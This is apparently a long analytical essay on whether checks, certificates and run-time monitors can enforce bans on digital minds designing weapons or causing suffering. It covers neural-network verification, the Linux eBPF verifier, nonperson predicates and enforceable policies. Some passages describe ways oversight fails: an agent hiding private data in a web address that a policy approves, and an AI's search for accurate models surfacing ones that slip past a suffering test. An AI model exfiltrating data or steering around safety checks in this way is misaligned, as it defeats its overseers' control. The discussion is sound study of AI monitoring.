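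Guaranteed halting therefore restores decidability if the guarantee covers endless input, but it also limits how much the agent can ever read. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a tractable number of possibilities. A supercomputer that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would need two weeks. But an agent limited to 80 bits of input could read only about ten characters of text before it halted.

The 2025 version also proposes giving an AI an objective that favors stopping. The objective would be a reward minus a penalty that grows with time, so that the penalty would eventually outweigh any reward for continuing. This guarantees halting only if the AI pursues that objective, and Melo and colleagues have just argued that whether an AI pursues its specified objective is undecidable. A counter outside the AI that switches it off after a fixed number of steps doesn't depend on the AI's objective.

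Their most practical suggestion is a filter like F, but with the judge replacing the comparison with X. It doesn't need to search through inputs, but somebody has to write the judge, which they call the main difficulty. It has the same weakness as F for the two bans on digital minds, because a judge that receives only inputs and outputs can't enforce a rule about the computation between them.

### Where neural networks stand

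A ReLU network, the simplest common kind of neural network, consists of layers of units that each add up weighted inputs and return the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If an inspector fixes which units return 0, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. But a network with k units can have up to 2^k such cases. In 2017, Katz and colleagues showed that checking these networks is NP-complete, and they also verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Nobody could try all 2^300 cases, so verification tools compute bounds that rule out most of them at once.

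In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a contest in which seven of these tools worked on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours for each set. Tools earned 10 points for a right answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claim that a rule had been broken only if it came with an input that actually broke it. The problem sets included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has more than a thousand times as many.

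The kind of question is a greater limitation than the size of the network. A typical problem is whether slight changes to the pixels of one picture can change the network's answer. Inspecting a mind would require a guarantee for every input, about a property that is harder to define than a label. Kaulen and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem even for the present questions.

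Most large language models use another architecture, the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and modest numerical precision can compute only what very shallow circuits can. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified transformer that attends to exactly one position at a time and answers yes or no to texts of any length. With fixed precision, these transformers are weaker than finite automata. For example, none of them can determine whether a row of a's has even length, which a two-state automaton can do.

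Weak programs can still be very hard to check. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a small transformer that accepts a text only if its blocks are numbered 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, and if the symbols in neighbouring blocks fit together in certain ways. With N digits instead of four, even the shortest acceptable text has 2^N blocks. They extend this idea to construct transformers that count up to 2^(2^N), which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10, so an equivalent automaton would have to be enormous.

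They conclude that deciding whether such a transformer ever answers yes is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Researchers have proved that no fast method exists for these problems, which they have not done for NP-complete problems. A class of programs can therefore be low on the ladder and still be useless to an inspector if the program texts are much shorter than the behaviour they describe.

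Transformers with unlimited precision are even harder to check, because two attention layers are enough to make the same question undecidable, according to *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025). *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that the question is also undecidable in general for state space models, a rival architecture. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying transformers and says that general positive results about decidability have yet to be explored. Real language models, however, have fixed precision and a maximum text length, so an inspector could in principle try every text.

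All this applies to a single pass, but language models make many. They write a word or part of a word, add it to the text and run again, so the text serves as memory. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown that a transformer with enough of these steps before its answer can compute anything that a polynomial-time program can. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans connected a language model to an external memory and had it simulate a universal Turing machine, without changing the model. If a model can run Python code, no such construction is necessary. In both cases, an inspector who has verified the network has verified only one part of a universal machine.

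### Certificates from the author

If a program's author can explain why it is safe, an inspector doesn't have to work that out. George Necula and Peter Lee turned this into a method called proof-carrying code in 1996. The receiver first publishes a policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. A simple procedure goes through a submitted program and produces a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The author attaches a proof of the formula, and the receiver checks it step by step. If somebody tampers with the program in transit, the procedure produces a different formula, and the old proof fails unless it also proves the new one.

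Each loop requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and stays true after every round. The program's author has to find it, which may take a lot of ingenuity, but checking it is routine. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed with no further supervision.

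These proofs are certificates of the kind in Pérez-Acle's rulebooks, so some compliant programs have none. An author whose program has no certificate can often write another program that does the same job and has one.

Digital minds may not have authors who could write such a proof. Training produces a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its answers improve, and the people who run the training usually can't explain how the result works, let alone prove what it will never do. The proof would also have to cover every memory the mind could acquire. For the suffering ban, the invariant would be something like "no reachable state is part of a computation that suffers", and nobody knows how to write that as a formula.

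Where certificates exist, they can make inspecting a mind less intrusive. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

For example, suppose you want to prove that you can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, but want to keep your colouring secret. You swap the three colours around at random, cover every country, and let the other person uncover any two neighbours. They see two different colours, but learn nothing about your colouring because of the swap. If your colouring had a fault, they would have some chance of finding it in each round, and would almost certainly find it after many rounds, each with a new swap. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson devised this method. It works for any statement with a short, quickly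 checkable certificate, because earlier research on NP-completeness had shown how to translate every such statement into a three-colouring question.

The owner of a mind could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its program, then prove that they know a program with that fingerprint and a valid proof that it obeys the policy, without revealing either. The hardware would then run only the program with that fingerprint. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built a system that does the main step for proofs written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. It handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in a larger library, taking up to 4.5 minutes per theorem. Software proofs are often much longer, so this is still far from practical for a mind. Hiding a proof also doesn't make it easier to find one.

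### The Linux verifier

Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, already runs some programs only after a verifier has checked them. These are eBPF programs, small programs that users can load into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do things like filter network traffic or measure performance. They are checked because a mistake in the kernel could crash the machine or expose everything on it.

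The verifier follows the paths through the program and records facts about each value, such as the range in which a number must lie. It refuses the program if any path might use a value that the program never set, touch memory outside the permitted areas, or call a kernel function that isn't on an approved list. The program gets 512 bytes of memory for its local values. Until 2019 the verifier refused every jump backwards, which ruled out loops. It now accepts a loop if it can follow it to the end, but refuses the program if it hasn't finished checking after a million instructions.

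This means the verifier refuses some safe programs. A programmer may test whether a position lies inside a table, and the compiler may then rearrange the code so that the verifier no longer connects the test with the table. The program is still safe, but the programmer has to rewrite it until the verifier accepts it. People tolerate this because the programs are short and someone is available to rewrite them.

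The verifier has also accepted dangerous programs. At a hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul exploited a mistake in how it tracked the ranges of 32-bit numbers. His program passed the check, then read and wrote forbidden kernel memory, which gave him full control of the machine. In 2023 Google researchers found another flaw, which had been in the kernel since 2019. To save time, the verifier skips paths equivalent to ones it has already checked, but it sometimes skipped a path that wasn't equivalent. The verifier is more than 20,000 lines long, and a bug in any of them can undermine the guarantee. Proof-carrying code requires much less trusted code, because the checker only has to check proofs. Many versions of Linux now let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

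These programs are guaranteed to stop, but even that guarantee allows a program to run for thousands of years. In 2022 the kernel gained a built-in function that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times. Jinghao Jia and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a program can put one such repetition inside another. If each round takes a billionth of a second, two levels take up to 20 hours and three levels up to about 19,000 years.

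### A checked mind can run unchecked programs

An eBPF program does one small job, but a digital mind might be able to think about anything, including other programs. If it can read a program's instructions and carry them out mentally, an inspector who has approved the mind's architecture still knows little about what it will do. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves a version of this for transformers. A single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if its prompt, the text it starts from, contains the right instructions.

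A sound check therefore can't approve such an architecture for all possible memory contents at once, because some of those contents include a program that does X. Checking the contents as well means judging arbitrary programs, which was the original problem.

Choosing a more restricted language doesn't avoid this problem. A loop-bounded language can't contain an interpreter for all its own programs, but like T′ it can run any program for a fixed number of steps. A mind written in such a language could therefore carry out any computation short enough to finish in its lifetime, so the restriction would exclude only computations that are too long for it to finish.

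One reply is that minds could do without the ability to follow arbitrary instructions. An inspector could admit programs that translate or play chess and refuse any that have this ability. That would work for tools, but it amounts to a ban on minds with general intelligence, since a person with a pencil and enough patience can also follow any program. The ban is easier to defend for minds that don't exist yet, because a rule about what people may create doesn't leave any existing mind paused.

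Another reply is that some guarantees hold whatever program an interpreter runs, because the interpreter can do only what its own instructions allow. A web page can contain any program, but the browser that runs it has no instruction for reading the files on your computer, so if the browser works correctly, no page can read them. Similarly, an inspector can check an architecture once and know that a mind built on it will never, for instance, send anything over a network.

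McCann (2026) builds an approach to AI governance on this in *The Two Boundaries*. He accepts that restricting the language would make programs checkable but would limit what they can do, and he prefers to leave them universal and remove their ability to act. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes programs that can only submit requests, such as "refund this customer", each written as a finite piece of data. A separate mechanism compares the request with a policy, records the decision, then carries out the request, denies it or passes it on for further authorisation. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because the mechanism checks the request, not the program that made it. Computer-checked proofs support the claim that no request can bypass the mechanism.

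A bad request is therefore stopped only if the policy rejects it. In McCann's example, an agent hides private data in the web address of a page it asks to open. The request would have to pass through the mechanism, but a policy that permits web browsing may well approve it. McCann acknowledges that his design will faithfully enforce a bad policy. He also writes that "Governance restricts effects, not computation." This is the larger difficulty for the two bans, because a mind could design a pathogen or simulate a victim without making any request.

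The legislators could try to turn these inner acts into requests, at least when they need a lot of computing. Suppose that a simulated person needs about 10¹⁵ elementary steps for each second of experience, a common rough estimate for a human brain. A mind that followed the simulation's instructions deliberately, one per second, would need about 30 million years to produce one second of suffering. To finish in a reasonable time, the mind would have to hand the instructions to a fast interpreter. An inspector could check that the architecture contains no such interpreter except one that runs only programs that come with a certificate.

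This would close one route to mind crime, but not the one in Arbital's example of Fred, where a mind forms a detailed model of a person simply by trying to predict him. The mind's own fast machinery runs that model, so there is no separate program to certify. The weapons ban would benefit even less, because designing a pathogen doesn't take 10¹⁵ steps per second. Human scientists design things by slow, deliberate thought, and a digital mind could do the same on any architecture that lets it reason about biology.

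## The case for tests that may answer "don't know"

An inspector can examine any program, rather than restrict which programs people may write, and admit that some can't be judged. Suppose a check answers either "cleared" or "don't know", and the inspector refuses every program that gets a "don't know". The check has to be sound, but it doesn't have to be complete. Rice's theorem allows such a check, as it allows restricted languages.

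### Nonperson predicates

*Nonperson Predicates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed a test of this kind to guard against what Bostrom later named mind crime. As in Arbital's example of Fred, the worry is that an AI's models of people may themselves be people. A nonperson predicate returns 1 for every program that is a person, and either 0 or 1 for every program that isn't. A program that gets a 0 is therefore definitely not a person, while one that gets a 1 may or may not be.

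Yudkowsky gave two reasons to aim for this instead of a complete test of personhood. First, it doesn't require a full theory of consciousness, only enough understanding to be sure that certain processes aren't conscious, though he suspected that in practice nobody can clear up half of the confusion about consciousness without clearing up the rest. Second, predicates can be combined. A 0 from any sound predicate is enough to clear a model, so a quick and crude one might clear most of the models an AI needs, and the AI would use subtler ones only when it models people. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial predicates to offer.

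In the comments, one reader suspected that the question is undecidable for the same reason as the halting problem. Another replied that this might well be provable but wouldn't affect the proposal. The reply is correct, as a similar test for halting shows. The test answers "runs forever" if a program begins with a loop that has no exit, and "don't know" otherwise. It is never wrong, even though no procedure decides the halting problem.

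### Running a program on intervals

Many sound but incomplete checks for ordinary software use a method called abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. Such a check runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. In an example from *Structural abstract interpretation, A formal study using Coq* (2008), the check records only whether each number is odd or even. Odd plus even is odd, so the check can work out whether a sum is odd or even without using the actual numbers. It also needs a description that means "could be anything", for numbers it has no information about.

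Another common description is an interval, which gives the smallest and largest value that a number could have. If x is 1 or 2, its interval is [1, 2]. Consider this program, where X is the forbidden act:

```
1   read x, a whole number from 0 to 10
2   y = x + 5
3   if y > 20, do X
4   z = y − x
5   if z > 8, do X
```

After line 1, x lies in [0, 10], so after line 2, y lies in [5, 15]. The program can do X in line 3 only if y is greater than 20. No number in [5, 15] is, so the interval for y at that point is empty. An empty interval means that the program can't reach that point, as Menezes (2024) explains in *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers*. If the program ended here, the check would clear it. One pass has covered all eleven inputs, and it would take no longer if there were a billion.

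At line 4, the intervals allow y − x to be as small as 5 − 10 = −5 and as large as 15 − 0 = 15. So z lies in [−5, 15], the condition in line 5 might be true, and the check answers "don't know". In fact y is always x + 5, so z is always 5 and the program never does X. This false refusal happens because the intervals record the range of each variable but not the relation between x and y.

The check is sound because each step keeps every value that could occur. A step may also add values that can't occur, which can lead to false refusals but never to a false clearance. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, remarks that people use intervals although they can't always prove safety, even if the property to prove is itself an interval (as "z is at most 8" is).

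A programmer can get the program cleared by changing line 4 to z = 5, which doesn't change the program's output or what it does to X. Alternatively, the inspector can use a richer kind of description, such as one Michael Karr devised that tracks linear equations between variables. It would record that y − x = 5 and clear the original program. But if line 4 were z = (x + 1) × (x − 1) − x × x, the check would again answer "don't know", even though z is always −1, because the formula multiplies variables and linear equations wouldn't help.

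Loops need one more step, called widening. If a loop keeps adding 1 to a number that starts at 0, the number's interval grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and so on, and the check might never finish. To make sure it finishes, the check at some point widens the interval to "0 or more", which loses information. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) reports Monniaux's complaint that widening can make a check unpredictable, so that a small and seemingly irrelevant change to a program alters the result.

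This guarantees soundness only if the check does what its designers intended. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) points out that people generally prove soundness on paper, so the proof may contain mistakes and the implementation may contain bugs. The Linux verifier, which also tracks ranges of numbers, had bugs of this sort.

### False refusals for every function

Richer descriptions remove some false refusals, and one might hope to confine the rest to programs that nobody wants. Take any sound check that always stops, a program B that breaks the ban, and a permitted program G, and write:

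```
p(x):
    run the check on p
    if the check clears p, run B on x
    otherwise, run G on x
```

If the check cleared p, p would behave like B and break the ban, which is impossible because the check is sound. So the check refuses p, and p computes the same function as G. Since G can be any permitted program, every permitted function has at least one program that the check wrongly refuses, even the function that returns 0 for every input.

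Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, prove a more general version. They give each program a description, which may cover what the program computes and also how it works, such as how fast its running time grows. If a procedure can decide membership in a set of programs, and the set contains every program with a certain description, then the set also contains at least one program with each of the other descriptions. Now suppose a check always either accepts or refuses, and refuses every program with a certain forbidden description. It then also wrongly refuses infinitely many programs, including at least one with each permitted description.

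The theorem has two conditions. First, there must be an interpreter whose runs have the same descriptions as the programs it runs. Second, if one program computes a value and passes it to another, the combination must have the description that the receiving program would have if the value came from outside. On suitable machines, the growth of running time meets both conditions. The number of variables a program uses doesn't, and neither does suffering, because the first program might suffer while computing the value. Hertel gave up on the template from Rice's proof for the same reason.

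The program p avoids this difficulty. For the suffering ban, the argument about p requires only that neither G nor running the check on p causes suffering. If so, p is an innocent program that the check refuses, and it computes any innocent function we choose.

However, if p is refused, its author can submit G instead. Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove a similar result for abstract interpretation. They show that no procedure can list exactly the programs on which a given analysis loses no precision for a given set of inputs. But a procedure can list a subset of these programs that includes at least one for every function they compute. Programmers therefore lose particular program texts but can still compute the functions they wanted.

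This is little help to a digital mind. A mind that the inspector refuses can't substitute another program with the same outputs, because that program might be a different mind or not a mind at all.

### What a gatekeeper can promise

How many false refusals are acceptable depends on which programs the inspector owes a clearance. Pérez-Acle makes this exact in his Theorem 4. Let P be the set of permitted programs, O the set of programs that a gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A the set that it does admit. The gatekeeper succeeds if

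O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

so that it admits everything it must and nothing that the rule forbids. Programs that are in P but not in O are optional. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can succeed exactly when some decidable set A satisfies this condition. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. Letting the gatekeeper toss coins makes no difference as long as it must never admit a forbidden program.

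The proof is two lines long, because a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict is a decision procedure for the set of programs it admits. The theorem separates two questions that the impossibility argument treats as one. If O equals P, then A must equal P, and for a ban on visible behaviour no such gatekeeper exists. If O is smaller, A need not equal P, and such a gatekeeper may exist. Pérez-Acle's example of an easy O is the set of programs with two instructions, which load a number and return it. An inspector can easily recognise these and refuse everything else.

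If O is finite, a suitable A exists, because A can be O itself. An inspector who only has to admit the innocent minds that exist today could therefore succeed in principle by using a list of those minds, although the theorem gives no method for compiling it.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often a crude check rejects machines that never do the forbidden act, X. He used the small finite machines that graph methods can classify exactly, and a check that admits a machine only if X appears nowhere in its table. Among the machines with three states, this check admitted 71.9% of those that never do X. Among the 5,153,632 machines with five states, it admitted 47.3%. It never admitted a forbidden machine. A larger machine has more places where X can appear in the table without ever happening, so we would expect the share to fall.

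For the rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds, his crude check admits only machines that publish nothing. Its share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Pérez-Acle warns that these losses come from the particular crude check, not from undecidability, since an exact method is available for every one of these machines. The machines are also nothing like minds, so the percentages don't indicate how many minds an inspector would refuse. But the trend is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a simple list of safe forms will remain adequate as programs grow.

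### Why no test is the best one

Every sound check for such a ban fails to approve some compliant program. Anyone can improve the check by adding that program to the ones it approves, so no sound check is the best one.

The same is true of Yudkowsky's toolbox. For each permitted program, there is a sound check that clears only that program, so all the sound checks together would clear every permitted program. But nobody can build this toolbox, because any procedure that lists enough checks to cover all the permitted programs must also list an unsound one. Otherwise, running the listed checks would confirm every permitted program, which no procedure can do.

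A "don't know" answer reflects the limits of the tests available at the time. If the inspector stores a refused mind instead of deleting it, a later test may clear it. For a paused mind that doesn't notice time passing, waiting fifty years might be much better than being erased, though it would still lose its place in the lives of everyone who went on without it.

### A sufficient condition for not suffering

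A sound check can clear a program only by finding a property that guarantees compliance. This can be easy for a ban on output, but for the suffering ban the property must guarantee that the program doesn't suffer. Arbital notes that even a partial list of unconscious programs requires solid knowledge of what is necessary for consciousness.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested clearing anything that can't learn, arguing that the only sign that something makes a creature happy is that the creature comes to do it more. But a person who could no longer learn could presumably still be in pain. The same reader would also clear anything less sentient than a tiny piece of a human brain, as long as there aren't too many of them. This assumes that we can compare how sentient two programs are, and Yudkowsky asks whether a human mind is the simplest kind that can be sentient. Another reader would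 clear functions that don't repeatedly apply the same operation, so one or two matrix multiplications would be safe. Integrated information theory offers some support for this, because it implies that networks without feedback aren't conscious. On the behavioural view, however, a lookup table can suffer without any repetition.

An inspector who doesn't know which theory of suffering is true could clear a program only if every theory implies that it doesn't suffer. A pocket calculator would probably pass. It doesn't behave like anyone in distress, so it doesn't suffer on the behavioural view, and it doesn't perform the computation that functionalists identify with suffering.

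In the 2015 wiki entry *Nonperson predicate*, Yudkowsky gives "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person" as an example of a test that is sound but useless. A useful test also has to clear programs that predict people, because an AI needs models of people that are good enough for its work. But a program that accurately predicts what a miserable person says can produce that person's replies. On the behavioural view, this may make the program suffer, whatever goes on inside it. The cautious inspector would therefore reject an accurate program of this kind.

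In Pérez-Acle's theorem, O now includes good models of people, and P excludes models that suffer. The theorem assumes that everything in O is in P. If every good enough model of a miserable person is also miserable, this assumption is false, and no check can succeed, even with unlimited computing power and even if everything is decidable.

Nobody knows whether the assumption holds. Arbital suggests that an efficient model might work with probabilities over many possible people and never settle on one exact person, so there might be nobody in it to suffer. People also predict their friends tolerably well, and we don't usually think this creates new people. If solving equations is harmless, every such model has a harmless equivalent, but that equivalent is far too slow to be a useful predictor.

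One could also make O smaller. Arbital considers building an AI that doesn't model other minds, or models them only in some narrow way that we are confident isn't sentient. Such an AI might still do important work in engineering, for example. This resembles the proposal to admit only programs built to be checked, and it has the same drawback, because a digital mind that can't model other minds in any depth can't have much of a social life.

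Even if researchers settle on a test, it might fail in two ways that Arbital describes. One is by approving any architecture that can run arbitrary programs. Simulating gravity in a solar system seems harmless, but an enormous system of orbiting bodies could in principle work as a computer, and that computer could run a person. A test must therefore check each simulation rather than approve all gravity simulations at once.

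A further difficulty is that an AI doesn't choose its models at random. If it searches for the most accurate model of Fred that the test will clear, and detailed simulations of Fred are unavailable, the next best candidate is likely to work like a detailed simulation without being detected as one. Suppose that only one model in a billion is a suffering person whom the test wrongly clears. Random choice would rarely select that model, but a search for accuracy might find it quickly, because what makes it a person also makes it accurate. A perfectly sound test would never clear such a model, but nobody can be confident that a test is sound if its soundness depends on a disputed theory of consciousness.

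### When the test is itself a mind

A test is also a program, and it might suffer. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined that an AI would have to create a model before testing it, which would be too late. Another answered that a snapshot of a model isn't conscious, so the test could examine the snapshot without running it. This works for some tests, such as scanning a program's text for a certain instruction, which doesn't require running the program.

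More precise tests come closer to running the program. An inspector who uses interval analysis on a paused mind that receives no input has a complete copy of its memory, so every interval starts with a single number, such as [7, 7]. Adding [7, 7] to [2, 2] gives [9, 9]. Until the analysis widens an interval, it goes through the same steps that the mind would have gone through, with every number written twice. If a computation can suffer, it is hard to see why writing the numbers twice would prevent the suffering.

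The inspector could blur the numbers from the start, but this would cause more false refusals, and nobody can say how much blurring is enough. Yudkowsky argued that a model full of abstractions may still be sentient, because an element marked "abstract" is still a working part of the computation. So the inspector faces a trade-off that doesn't arise for the weapons ban, where an isolated analysis can be as precise as anyone likes.

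A commenter on Arbital pointed out that running the test on a program might create a person even if running the program would not. Using the test to check first whether it is safe to run on that program doesn't solve the problem, because that check might also create a person and would need its own check, and so on without end.

We can stop this regress by proving once, in some other way, that running the test never causes suffering on any input. This seems easy for a test that scans text. But if running a paused mind can cause suffering, then so can interval analysis, unless its designers force it to widen its intervals early. The tests we can most easily trust not to cause suffering are therefore the crude ones, which also refuse the most programs.

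Hertel's theorem about detectors that aren't conscious is less of a threat than it seems, because his detectors have to answer yes or no. A test that isn't conscious can answer "don't know" about his program D. D runs its conscious part only if the answer is no, so "don't know" leads to one more false refusal, which does no harm.

Arbital warns that an AI could not safely search for a good test without already having one, because it may simulate people to work out what they would say about consciousness after long reflection. Yudkowsky defended this view in the comments on the article. His critic there found it implausible that a system would need to simulate anyone just to flag which computations might be mind crime. The critic argued that even a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky's opinions is enough to see that he would object to a literal simulation of himself, and that the AI could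 ask about marginal cases or avoid them.

The critic seems right that an AI could avoid the worst cases in this way, since a rule such as "don't simulate a particular person neuron by neuron" takes no deep philosophy to apply. But such a rule allows every model it doesn't list, including those nobody thought of, and Yudkowsky expects a search for accurate models to find just those. A nonperson predicate avoids this problem by allowing only the models it clears. The disagreement is partly about how hard the AI searches, which may differ between designs.

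### Whose thoughts the test refuses

Yudkowsky meant the nonperson predicate for an AI that isn't a person, and according to Arbital, he also wanted to use it to make sure the AI wasn't one. Applied to a whole digital mind, the predicate would always answer "don't know", because the mind is a person. To enforce the suffering ban, the inspector must therefore test parts of the mind and decide which parts count as another mind inside it.

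One reader of the essay proposed defining a simulation as any part of an AI that can't access all the information the AI has. A simulated Fred, for instance, doesn't know that he is in a simulation. But most parts of a brain can't access everything the brain stores. The part that keeps a person's balance can't access their childhood memories. By this definition, much of a digital mind's ordinary machinery would count as a simulation and need to pass the test.

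When the refused program is a step in a digital mind's own thinking, the mind can't complete that thought. A test for suffering minds should easily clear thoughts about prime numbers or the weather. It would most often answer "don't know" about thoughts that resemble a suffering person, such as imagining how a grieving friend feels, remembering a parent's last illness, or working out a character in a tragic novel. The false refusals of a ban meant to protect people from cruelty would therefore interfere most with sympathy. A mind might also want to imagine its own future in detail to avoid a terrible mistake, and a vivid model of itself making that mistake could easily be refused.

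The mind could still think about these subjects in other ways. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a reader suggested that the test would forbid particular methods of considering a hypothesis rather than the hypothesis itself. A mind forbidden to simulate its grieving friend can still reason that people in mourning often want company. How much the mind would lose under this restriction depends on how much of our own understanding of others comes from something like simulation, and psychologists disagree about that.

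For the weapons ban, the harm would fall largely on other people. A sound test would have to reject any line of thought about viruses that it couldn't show to be harmless, which probably includes much vaccine research. Patients would then unknowingly go without treatments that nobody had been allowed to think of.

A mind can complain if the inspector's test wrongly refuses one of its thoughts, but if the test wrongly clears a thought, the victim is a simulated person whom nobody outside may ever hear from. Legislators who respond to complaints would therefore tend to make the test too lenient. A mind that objects to a refusal might ask for a more precise test, but if the thought does contain someone who suffers, the more precise test is more likely to bring that person into existence.

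## The case for watching the computation as it runs

All the checks so far are done before a program runs. A run-time monitor observes a computation while it runs and can stop it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do. The same is true of the governor that makes a robot idle whenever it is about to do X.

Monitoring would also free many of the minds that never do X but that a strict inspector keeps paused. A mind that no check can clear could run anyway, and the monitor would interrupt it only if it was about to do X. The program q, which never does X but which a sound rulebook can't certify, would run undisturbed. But the monitor would have to stay on as long as the mind ran because, as Pérez-Acle points out, watching a program catches every violation of a prohibition but never clears it for good.

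### Rules that a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out what kinds of rules a monitor can enforce. His monitor follows a program step by step and stops it if the next step would break the rule. Its decision can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

Schneider derives three conditions from this. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend only on that run, not on other possible runs. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step may undo the violation. And every run that breaks the rule must do so after finitely many steps. Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. Leslie Lamport introduced the idea in 1977 for requirements that some "bad thing" never happens.

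For example, a rule might forbid a program to send messages after it has read a file, so that it can't leak the contents. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program at its first attempt to send a message.

"Every customer who pays eventually gets the service" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the service may still come. A monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver, but the seller may still do nothing. A rule against revealing a secret is not a safety property either, because a monitor observes only one run, and whether the output depends on the secret is determined by what the program would have done if the secret had been different.

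A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose a program must never keep anyone waiting for more than ten seconds. A run breaks this rule at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping the program, because the clock keeps running. It can enforce a limit on the number of program steps, because a stopped program takes no more steps. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

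Once somebody has defined the forbidden acts, both bans on digital minds are safety properties, because a mind that designs a weapon or causes suffering does so at some point in its run, and nothing it does later changes that. It is not yet clear whether a monitor can prevent these acts or only observe them.

### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compared monitors with two other ways to enforce a rule: checking a program before it runs and rewriting it.

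A check that always gives the right answer can enforce only decidable rules. The rule "stop within 100 steps" is decidable even for programs that read endless input. A program can read at most 100 symbols in 100 steps, so the inspector can run the program on every possible sequence of 100 symbols.

No algorithm can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will ever write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. But a monitor can enforce a rule against such writes by stopping the program when it is about to make one. To catch the write in time, the monitor works out before each step what the program would do next for every symbol it might read.

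Hamlen and colleagues illustrate rewriting with the example of a secret file. An untrusted program may ask for a list of the files in a folder, but it must behave exactly as it would if the secret file didn't exist. A monitor can't enforce this, even by running a second copy of the program that doesn't have the file. The two copies may behave the same way at different speeds, so the monitor might have to wait without limit for one of them before it could compare them. A rewriter can change the program so that the list it receives leaves out the secret file. This has no effect on a program that would have ignored the file, and it prevents any other program from reacting to it, so nobody has to find out which kind of program it is.

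A rewriter must turn every program into one that keeps the rule, without changing the behaviour of programs that already keep it. The program F, which runs p and returns 0 whenever p would have returned X, is such a rewrite of p. A rewriter can also build a monitor into a program by inserting a test before each step that might break the rule.

Rewriting also has limits, since no rewriter can enforce the rule "stop on at least one input" while changing only the behavior of programs that break it. Suppose one could, and take any program M. Let M′ be a program that reads a number i and a text s, runs M on s for i steps, stops if M has stopped by then, and otherwise loops forever. The rewritten version of M′ must stop on some input (i, s), which we can find by trying more and more inputs for longer and longer. We then run M on s for i steps. If M stops, it obeys the rule. If it doesn't, M′ loops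 on (i, s) but its rewritten version stops there, so the rewriter has changed what M′ does. M′ must then break the rule, which means that M never stops on any input. We could therefore decide, for every program M, whether it stops on at least one input, and no procedure can do that.

### Before and after the act

A monitor may detect a violation too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to programs and can't forcibly take it back. When a program signals that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program. The first program must never use the resource after that signal. A monitor will detect a program that breaks this rule, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, at the time of the signal, whether the program will ever use the resource again, which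 is the halting problem.

Taken literally, the weapons ban faces the same difficulty. A test that recognises a finished design in a mind's memory can do so only after the mind has designed the weapon. But people forbid such designs because somebody might build the weapon, and that requires the design to get out. A monitor that controls everything the mind sends can stop the mind and erase the design before it gets out. It could also restore the mind from a copy made an hour earlier. But a deterministic program given the same inputs will do the same thing again, so the monitor would also have to change something, perhaps by warning the mind.

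The monitor may also hold messages back. Hamlen and colleagues discuss monitors that can suppress a program's actions and perform them later. If every run is certain to end, such a monitor can enforce any rule that a procedure can check on finished runs. It withholds all the program's actions until the run ends, then performs or discards them all. A monitor could screen a mind's letters this way, although this would delay them. But it can't hold back a simulated person's pain while it decides whether to allow it.

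A monitor can detect suffering only after it has begun, so how much harm it can prevent by stopping the computation depends on how often it checks. Some researchers estimate that a brain simulated on a computer could run up to a million times faster than a biological one. If a monitor checked such a simulation once a second, a simulated person could experience more than eleven days of suffering between checks.

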